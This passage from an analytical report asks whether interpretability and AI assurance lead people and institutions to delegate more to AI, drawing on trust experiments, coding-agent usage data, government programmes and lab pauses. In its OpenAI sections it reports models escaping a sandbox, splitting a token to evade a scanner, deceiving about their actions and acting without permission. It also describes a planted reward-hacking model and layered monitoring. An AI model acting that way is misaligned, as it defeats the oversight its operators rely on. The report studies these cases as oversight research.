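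The road evidence counts against assuming that people will entirely offset a safety improvement by taking more risk. It isn't a close guide to institutions, though, because a ministry with a written threshold would respond to good news deliberately. Henderson describes a closer case. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter asked to undo her seat belt and fetch a book, and after discussing it with his wife he slowed to 55. A driver who deliberately slows down when protection is reduced may also deliberately speed up when it improves, and officials who meet to decide what a clearance allows are making the same kind of calculation.

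Competition might strengthen the response, because racing drivers can use any extra margin of safety to race harder. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes to the cars between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But rivals can also take more risks and still end up much safer. Henderson also cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers even though accidents became more frequent.

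Henderson thinks people misread the effect as pure waste. He points out that driving faster saves time, and that Peltzman asked only whether the rules had reduced deaths, not whether drivers were better off. The ministry's extra delegation was worth having for the same reason. But faster driving also endangers pedestrians, who get none of the benefit. Suppose the ministry ignores nine-tenths of the harm a misaligned system would do, because it falls on claimants and taxpayers. Its thresholds are then ten times too high, and it delegates letters and audits without a test, at a true expected loss of 5.5. With a test that catches 90% of misaligned systems, it also delegates benefit payments, and the loss is 5.55 if systems that fail the test go unused, so the public is no safer. With a test that catches 99%, the loss drops to 0.555, but only because the ministry has no fourth function to delegate.

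## Evidence from users and firms

The threshold model assumes that officials who receive good news about an AI system act on it. Experiments and records of use can show whether people really delegate more when they have better grounds for trust. The ministry's inspectors, for example, might start accepting more of the audit system's choices because it now explains why it picked a restaurant, because its last thousand choices recovered a lot of tax, or because researchers examined its internals and found no hidden aims. Only the researchers' finding is interpretability assurance. Most of the evidence concerns explanations and experience, which can raise trust even in a system that has hidden aims.

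### Explanations

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each participant saw photographs, specifications and asking prices for 16 cars, along with an AI's opinion of each price. The experimenters chose the cars so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. Half the participants also read short explanations that the AI had written.

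People who read explanations followed the AI's correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They also followed wrong advice slightly more often (62.3% against 60.0%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on correct and wrong advice, so the results don't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. However, only a quarter of the advice was wrong, which makes it harder to detect whether explanations changed how often people followed it. The simplest reading is that explanations made people agree with the AI a little more often whatever it advised. Because the AI was usually right, their accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

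Participants would have been even more accurate if they had agreed with the AI more often. Even the group with the most information judged only 66.9% of the cars correctly, while someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. When participants overruled the AI, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right. People who favour handing decisions to AI could fairly cite this result, though it comes from a task where mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

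Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overruled wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The display changed their behaviour only when the two assessments agreed. Participants took this agreement as confirmation, although the experimenters had made sure that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. A ministry could make the same mistake if it relied on agreement between two inspection methods that miss the same faults.

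Other experiments also suggest that people respond more to having an explanation than to its content. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who read a model's reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. In an experiment cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people took explanations as a general sign of competence and didn't evaluate each one, which may explain these results.

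The kind of information matters, however. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had to decide whether AI answers about a document were true. A language model's explanation made them rely on the answers more than they did with the document alone, while another aid, TopK, made them rely on the answers less, perhaps too little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more often also reported relying on the AI more (a weak correlation of 0.26), while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. People who already distrusted the AI may simply have been more likely to turn to the evidence. Still, the pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a better-informed boss delegates less.

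Not every explanation changes behaviour. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what change in the case would have led the AI to a different result. Only those that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance, and the effect vanished when the experimenters hid key features of the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors found in 2021 that people don't necessarily follow an interpretable model more than an opaque one. Studies that measure only what people report can miss whether their behaviour changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), full explanations clearly raised programmers' trust scores, but a higher score doesn't mean that they checked less code.

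These results give limited support to the fear that better interpretability will speed up delegation. Explanations often raise reliance, but by modest amounts, and mostly without helping people find mistakes. In the used-car trial, the AI wrote its own explanations, so they were not evidence that it was honest. If almost any fluent account of an AI's reasoning leads people to rely on it more, an accurate inspection might raise their reliance just as much without making it any better informed.

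### Stated reliability and formal proof

Telling users how reliable a system is comes closer to assurance than giving them an explanation does. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to grant a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned a small payment for each correct decision.

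Some participants knew nothing about the individual systems. Others saw an accuracy rating that identified most, but not all, of the bad ones. The rating helped people choose better systems and raised their earnings where good systems were reasonably common, but it did not change how often they delegated. Similarly, a ministry might use an inspection report to switch AI suppliers without delegating more work to AI.

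Another 30 people received enough information to identify the good systems with certainty. They knew that the system they chose would be right nine times out of ten, which came close to accurate assurance about performance. People working alone usually get about 55% of such decisions right, so nearly everyone should have delegated everything. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions and so lost around a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason. Some people may also have enjoyed making the decisions, like the minister who wanted to choose audits herself.

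This is the best experimental evidence against assuming that correct confidence leads directly to delegation. But the study had only 30 participants, who played for very small sums. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that telling people how accurate a system was could increase their reliance on it, and that telling them how uncertain it was could reduce that reliance. Institutions may also behave differently, because a finance minister who turns down a large saving has to defend that choice in the next budget.

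The closest test of verified safety is an online experiment reported in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). The 520 participants were asked to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to say how much of it they would let a financial adviser invest. For most of them, the adviser was an AI. Of these, some were told nothing about its quality, some that a well-known German inspection body had certified it, and some that mathematicians had formally verified it. Formal verification proves that a system has a given property, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious client, for every possible input. No method of reading a model's internals can yet provide such a strong guarantee.

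On average, people entrusted €51,673 to the AI without a label, €54,454 to the certified AI and €56,020 to the verified AI. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.538). The labels did not raise self-reported trust either, although people with the verified adviser felt that they understood it better. People entrusted an average of €59,696 to a certified human adviser, significantly more than the average for the three AI advisers.

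The result doesn't rule out an effect of verification. The amounts varied so much from person to person that the true difference between the verified and unlabelled advisers could plausibly be anywhere from €3,000 less to €12,000 more for the verified adviser. Participants also read a warning that verification did not guarantee proper standards in the adviser's work, which may have cancelled some of the reassurance. Few of them could have judged a mathematical proof, whereas a ministry can employ people who can.

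Tausch and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which other researchers have called the trust tipping point. On this account, a label raises trust in a system that people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. If that is right, experiments with friendly financial advisers will underestimate how much assurance raises trust in a system that people suspect of plotting against them.

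### Trust through use

Participants in the inheritance experiment later learned that their adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. According to Tausch and colleagues, this news affected trust much more than the adviser's label had. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes more generally how people raise their estimate of an AI's reliability when they see it succeed and lower it when they see it fail.

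In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, defines an AI's trustworthiness as the probability that it will do what someone relies on it to do, given all the evidence about its behaviour. People can gather that evidence by running the system whenever they like and observing its output. Shen argues that this ability is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, then gradually stop.

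Shen grants that interpretability can provide evidence from fewer observations and can help when people haven't specified exactly what they want from a system. But a user then has to decide whether to trust the explanation too, and a weak model that people understand may be less trustworthy than a strong one they don't.

This account of how people come to trust tools is convincing, but it deliberately leaves out the possibility that worried the ministry. An AI, unlike a pacemaker, might behave well while a user is checking it in order to fail later. Research on trust between people usually considers whether the other person means well and keeps to their principles. Shen drops both on the grounds that an AI is a tool without moral agency, and treats it as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. The model that wrote insecure code only for 2024 also fits that description,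 and a user who could run it at will would have found the flaw only by trying that year.

So Shen may be right about why people delegate but wrong about what justifies delegating to a system that might deceive them. If people come to trust a system just by using it, researchers can't slow delegation much by withholding assurance, and providing it would mainly reveal which systems don't deserve the trust they already have.

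In field data, people give AI more freedom as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with people slowly building trust.

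But experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic suggests that the experienced users had stopped approving each step and instead monitored the work and stepped in when something went wrong. In Kokotajlo's terms, they had extended more trust, because the tool could now do harm before they noticed, but had kept part of the decision-making. Counting only approvals would have made them look much less involved than they were.

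Several things besides trust could explain the figures. Some users may have changed the default setting because they found it annoying. People who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group behind. Experienced users may attempt harder projects, which need more correction. Software is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works.

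The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumping each time a better model came out, and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more independence than users were giving them. If so, users could delegate more to the models they already have, and assurance is one of the things that might lead them to do so.

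Anthropic's own staff also came to supervise the tool less. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude itself. Amodei, the company's chief executive, thought at the time that dependable interpretability was still years away. The figures cover coding sessions, so they don't measure how much of the company's research is directed by AI. But they show that people who knew how immature interpretability was still supervised AI less as its results improved.

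Developers more widely have also adopted coding agents without waiting for reliable interpretability. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Personal decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that people delegate more when they can't check the answer, though one might expect them to delegate less. Someone asking whether to leave a partner, for example, can't test an AI's answer the way a programmer can test its code. Two of the paper's four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

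Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Deferring to an AI doesn't by itself count as disempowerment, and neither does losing a skill one no longer needs, such as navigating by the stars. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had another model rate each conversation, for example by whether the user had handed over decisions that depended on personal values.

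Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them and came back for the next message. A few said things like "it wasn't me" and regretted it later.

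In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, but approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

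Some of these users handed Claude intimate decisions although none had received any evidence about its aims. This counts against the idea that suspicion of hidden aims is what generally holds delegation back. It also shows how people could lose influence while keeping the formal power to decide. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly pass on the AI's judgments, important work could drift away from human values even though humans still formally approve it.

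### What firms and investors say holds them back

A manager who tells a survey that her firm doesn't trust AI agents may mean that the agents make mistakes, that nobody knows who would be liable, or that the agents might be pursuing aims of their own. Finding that an agent has no hidden aims would ease only the last worry. Her answer may also be wrong, because people often give a respectable reason for a choice they made for some other reason.

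Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of people who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, certification did not significantly change how much money people handed over. People in an earlier study rated a formal verification seal for AI as more important than a transparency seal, but in the experiment the verified adviser attracted hardly more money than the certified one. A bank relying on surveys might have expected a large response to either label.

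Expected time savings can affect delegation more than people's answers about trust suggest. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that summarises research. Trust received the lowest average score of anything they rated, yet 22 said they would accept the system's summaries and reports without checking. Participants who expected it to save them more time were somewhat more willing to do so, which fits the threshold model.

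Anthropic studied nearly a million actions that AI agents took through the service it sells to other companies and developers. It estimated that 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, also found that the agents companies use tend to be simple and supervised by people.

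This caution is compatible with fear of hidden aims, but ordinary fear of mistakes would produce the same safeguards. The distribution across industries suggests that firms are mainly worried about mistakes. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions, and no other field for more than a few percent. Agents take many small steps when they write code, which inflates its share. But firms that mainly suspected the models' aims would be unlikely to start with software, where an agent can plant a security hole. Anthropic's explanation is that code is easy to test, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance can take a lot of effort.

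People also supervised complex work less than simple work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. A firm that sincerely requires human approval may therefore get less of it on the work where errors would be hardest to find.

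### A test of assurance about aims

Almost none of this evidence tests what happens when people learn, correctly, that an AI has no hidden aims. The car buyers read explanations, and the people sorting hotel reviews saw accuracy scores. The evidence from investors came closest, but the proof they received was about whether the adviser followed its clients' preferences, and nobody had given them a reason to suspect it of anything worse.

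A better experiment could give tax officials control of a simulated ministry and pay them according to its results. Researchers would plant hidden aims in 5% of the AI systems, tell the officials that they had done this, and let them decide separately whether to hand over letters, audits and benefit payments. One group would learn nothing more. A second would read the system's explanations of its choices, a third would see its record on a thousand past cases, and a fourth would receive the result of an inspection with known error rates. If 40% of officials in the first group handed over audits, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% in another group.

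Before any of this, the officials would say what was keeping them from delegating. If someone named hidden aims but kept the audits after a clear inspection, they would have had another reason for keeping them. Comparing functions would be just as useful. If a good inspection led officials to delegate benefit payments but didn't change how much they delegated letters, they would be responding to danger much as the threshold model predicts. If they delegated more of everything by the same amount, they would be treating the inspection as a general sign of quality, as the car buyers treated explanations.

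A laboratory game can't reproduce an election or a competitor, so the next step would be a trial in real offices. A country with sixty regional tax offices could give thirty, chosen at random, the inspection results for their AI system a year before the others. The ministry would then compare how many audits each group handed to the system, how often officials overruled it, and how many departing staff the offices replaced. It would also have to track offices that received no results but saw their neighbours cutting costs, because they might delegate more without learning anything about the AI's aims.

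## Evidence from governments and AI laboratories

Nobody has run that trial in tax offices, but governments and AI companies have already had to decide how much evidence of safety they need before going ahead. Several governments want to understand AI better so that they can use it more. In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly paused work on its own systems, resumed it after adding safeguards, and published much of its reasoning.

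### Assurance for the sake of adoption

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, whose text appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). According to the plan, engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake. Fundamental breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness could allow the United States to use AI much more fully in that work. The plan therefore recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

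Amodei had made much the same argument three months earlier. The officials used it to justify funding the research, whereas people who worry that humans will lose influence use it as a warning.

The plan also lists obstacles that interpretability wouldn't remove. It says sectors such as healthcare adopt AI slowly partly because they distrust or don't understand it, but also because regulation is complicated and they lack clear standards for managing risk. The plan asks defence and intelligence officials to compare their use of AI regularly with that of America's rivals, and to adapt in response. If a rival's army automated its logistics, this comparison would push the Pentagon to follow whether or not anyone could read a model's aims. However, Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* points out that the plan only recommends these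 actions.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, presents interpretability as a way to "enable wider AI adoption" in its memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The memo repeats a national commission's warning from 2021 that if AI systems are dangerously unpredictable, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. It recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems, perhaps by counting their ignorance of how a system works as part of its cost. Suppose an opaque system costs £10 million and an interpretable one £11 million. If officials add £2 million to the opaque system's price for the risk, they buy the interpretable one. But the opaque system's supplier could still win the sale by cutting its price to £8 million. The memo also concedes that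 there is no agreed way yet to rank systems by interpretability.

The UK government has gone further in paying for AI assurance of all kinds, creating an £11 million fund for new methods. It said it would explore using the fund to try these methods in its AI Adoption Hubs alongside new AI technology. It also acknowledged that the quality of the assurance already on sale is unclear, and cited a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Officials can evidently use assurance to promote AI adoption before they know whether the assurance is accurate.

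According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors now ask for assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade body whose members may profit from this demand. If techUK is right, a firm without such evidence could struggle to fund or insure an AI project even if the project is legal.

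These documents record what officials and lobbyists expect. None of them measures whether agencies gave a model more work once they understood it better.

### The American programme in late 2026

In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a programme that implements the Action Plan's recommendation. DARPA's *AI Forge* correctly describes the link between this research and faster adoption by industry and federal agencies as a hypothesis.

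The programme's research guide, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA wants systems that can act faster than traditional human oversight allows, so some decisions would no longer wait for a person. It also wants models that detect the limits of their competence and pause for human guidance when the stakes are high. Such a model would return some decisions to people even if the military trusted it. The guide also warns that automatically generated explanations can be fluent but false, and so can lead operators to trust a system too much.

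Universities were eager to join the programme, but it had produced little by late 2026. In August, GovSignals' page *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The programme later added AI assurance as a fourth research area, and GovSignals describes part of its purpose as justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. When the Action Plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists had warned that the plan would remain aspirational without funding, staff and clear timelines.

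The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026) quotes an analyst who told investors in October that the government was allocating $1 trillion to defence, of which $13.5 billion would go to autonomous systems and AI. The money was available before AI Forge had published any findings, so opacity can't have been stopping the Pentagon from buying AI, though it may still affect what commanders let the systems do. The figure doesn't show how many decisions these systems will take, since soldiers may supervise many of them closely.

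### AI in public office

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take over decisions on public contracts and free them from corruption. Diella had started the year as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website, so officials had some experience of the system, but on a very different task from awarding contracts. At the announcement, the government gave no details of how people would oversee Diella or prevent someone from manipulating it.

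Rama's case for Diella rested on distrust of human officials. A government that thinks one in five of its tenders is corrupt may prefer an uninspected AI even if it sees a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned. It could therefore give AI a prominent role without first establishing the AI's goals. This comparison omits the scale of the possible harm, since a compromised AI could corrupt every contract, while a dishonest official corrupts only some. The appointment was also partly for show, since Rama himself remained formally responsible for the system.

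Pakistan's revenue board likewise needed only a circular to move the selection of tax cases from its officers to software. These two governments show that a public body can move decisions to a machine by order, for reasons that have little to do with evidence about the machine's aims. Two examples can't show how often suspicion of AI holds other governments back, because the cautious ones have no appointment to announce.

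### How OpenAI stopped and restarted work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links permission to develop and release models directly to evidence. The company may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have such safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more informative case, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff tried it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed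 environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on GitHub. On another task it tried to get other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Its engineers wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to retain instructions during long sessions, and gave users a better view of what it was doing. They also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence could be unacceptable even when each step seemed acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. The engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity.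 It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

The evidence was weaker than a ministry would want before handing over benefit payments to AI. The tests came from failures the company already knew about, and the company itself rated how serious the misses were. One miss it considered minor was a command that, if it had not timed out, would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine.

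In the token case, the model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was bypassing the scanner. Researchers might have truthfully reported that it had no hidden aims, but the report wouldn't have prevented the behaviour. Access was restored because of evidence that people could catch the model when it went too far.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August the company announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out what had stopped and on what terms it could restart:

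- Directly after the attack, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each workload separately and let it resume if the new controls made it safe.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it strengthened its research environments and monitored more of the work.
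- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs supplied more evidence of alignment. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it started the run again on 28 August.

Only the last of these explicitly made further evidence about the model's behaviour a condition of continuing. For the others, OpenAI mainly needed to know that it could contain a model and notice misbehaviour. The company also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools, so some runs lacked the safeguards that justified restoring one model.

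Anthropic said in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had similarly halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes resuming this training with stronger containment.

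### When an assessment blocks a release

In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken, and was also worse about proceeding without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

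OpenAI's decision not to sell a finished model is the clearest case of assessment reducing deployment. The reduction may be temporary, since OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The bad result delayed the product, and the engineers learned from it what to fix.

The lack of a test can also delay a release. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold off on publicly releasing another model, GPT-5.6, and approved access customer by customer. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, calls this a licensing regime without defined standards and says officials wanted time to finish a framework for testing models. Companies have a commercial reason to help with such work. In August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported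 that they were proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts.

The same test can raise or lower the amount of delegation, depending on what an institution would have done without it. Suppose two ministries each have a hundred AI systems, of which five are misaligned. Both use a test that catches 90% of misaligned systems and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, so about 91 systems pass. One ministry had intended to use all hundred and now holds back nine, while the other had refused to use any without evidence and now uses 91.

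OpenAI has been moving from the first ministry's position towards the second's. It was already using its long-horizon model internally when it discovered the failures that its tests had missed. By 28 September, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it believed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes such arguments harder to construct than in aviation or nuclear power.

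In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model can move from research to employee use and another before public release. The company said that its requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". Requiring evidence slows anyone who lacks it, and better evidence then lets them move faster. People who want to protect human influence could therefore support strict requirements and still worry about research that makes those requirements easy to meet.

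OpenAI's latest proposal would set industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could change as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass. If legislators adopted something like it, better safety assurance could lead quite directly to more powerful systems, though not necessarily to delegating more decisions to them.

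### What the checks relied on

Very little of this evidence came from interpretability. OpenAI replayed old failures, read models' reasoning and actions, cut its research computers off from the internet, and had its strongest models try to escape. GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment tests that compared what it did with what it should have done and told users.

The main exception is the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August. Classifiers first inspect a model's internal activations at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The finance ministry's verdict on what its system would aim at in future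 was a much stronger claim than these warnings about what a model may be doing now.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it oversees. Better interpretability could reduce that overhead. If a company spends £100 million a year running its models and another £20 million monitoring them, interpretability tools that safely halved the monitoring costs would save £10 million a year, some of which would probably pay for more AI work. Reliable interpretability might therefore speed delegation by making it cheaper, even in companies where distrust of AI had never limited it.

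In its November post, OpenAI said that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on containment. It kept using models that it didn't fully trust, which weakens the claim that people will hold back from AI until someone can verify its aims. But containment suits a laboratory better than a benefits office, where a system needs access to real accounts to be useful. OpenAI says that alignment matters more as a model gains wider access. A verdict on a model's aims would therefore make the most difference in jobs where containment works worst, which include making many of the decisions that give institutions their power over people.

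OpenAI also judges most of this evidence itself. Under its framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. Outside pressure is weak. The safety accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary and 308 words long, and his administration had earlier cancelled a requirement to share safety test results with the government. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". A company that rejects its own model also falls behind its rivals. thezvi thought that scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra had left Anthropic in a strong position, and suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models in return.

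Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to let AI improve itself without people must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Inspecting an AI system could not satisfy the second condition. Even if researchers one day showed that a self-improving system would stay under control, voters or the people they elect would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

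## What interpretability can verify, and what a correct verdict leaves open

OpenAI relied mainly on containment and watching what its models did. Anthropic makes more use of interpretability, and its work shows that researchers are still far from being able to reach the verdict that the finance ministry received. They can now sometimes detect a concealed aim from a model's internals, but they can't yet show that a model has none.

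### How researchers look for an aim

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Most neurons mean little by themselves, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. They can use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

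Circuits show how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Auditors might look for secret loyalties with a probe, which is a type of classifier. Researchers choose the concept a probe detects, such as deception, in advance, so it can find only what someone thought to look for.

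An active "deception" feature doesn't prove that a model is deceiving anyone, since it could also be active when the model reads a crime novel. Researchers therefore change the feature and see whether the model behaves differently. For example, Anthropic amplified one model's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The brain scan and the 2027 goal

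Amodei hopes these methods will lead to a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. As a step towards this, Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Even meeting that goal might not be enough for the ministry, which mainly fears one problem and must not miss it.

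Anthropic tested its early methods in an auditing game. One team trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with it. According to Amodei, several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But these teams had been told to look for a flaw. The ministry's inspectors wouldn't know whether there was one, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

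Anthropic's more recent commitments on interpretability were more modest. *Previous goals* (2026) records the company's promise to make its alignment assessments more systematic by 1 October 2026, using interpretability to learn something that behavioural tests alone wouldn't show. Anthropic was highly confident that it would achieve the rest of the goal but only moderately confident about the interpretability part. It also warned that there might not be enough time to apply interpretability to a new frontier model before release.

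Anthropic (2026) retired that goal on 19 October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and supplied evidence for all its recent system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a new model. It had tested its arguments for its models' alignment less extensively than it had intended. The retired goal differed from the one Amodei announced for 2027, but Anthropic describes interpretability in the update as useful evidence and doesn't claim reliable detection. None of the roadmap's remaining goals is about interpretability.

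### Words that a model doesn't write

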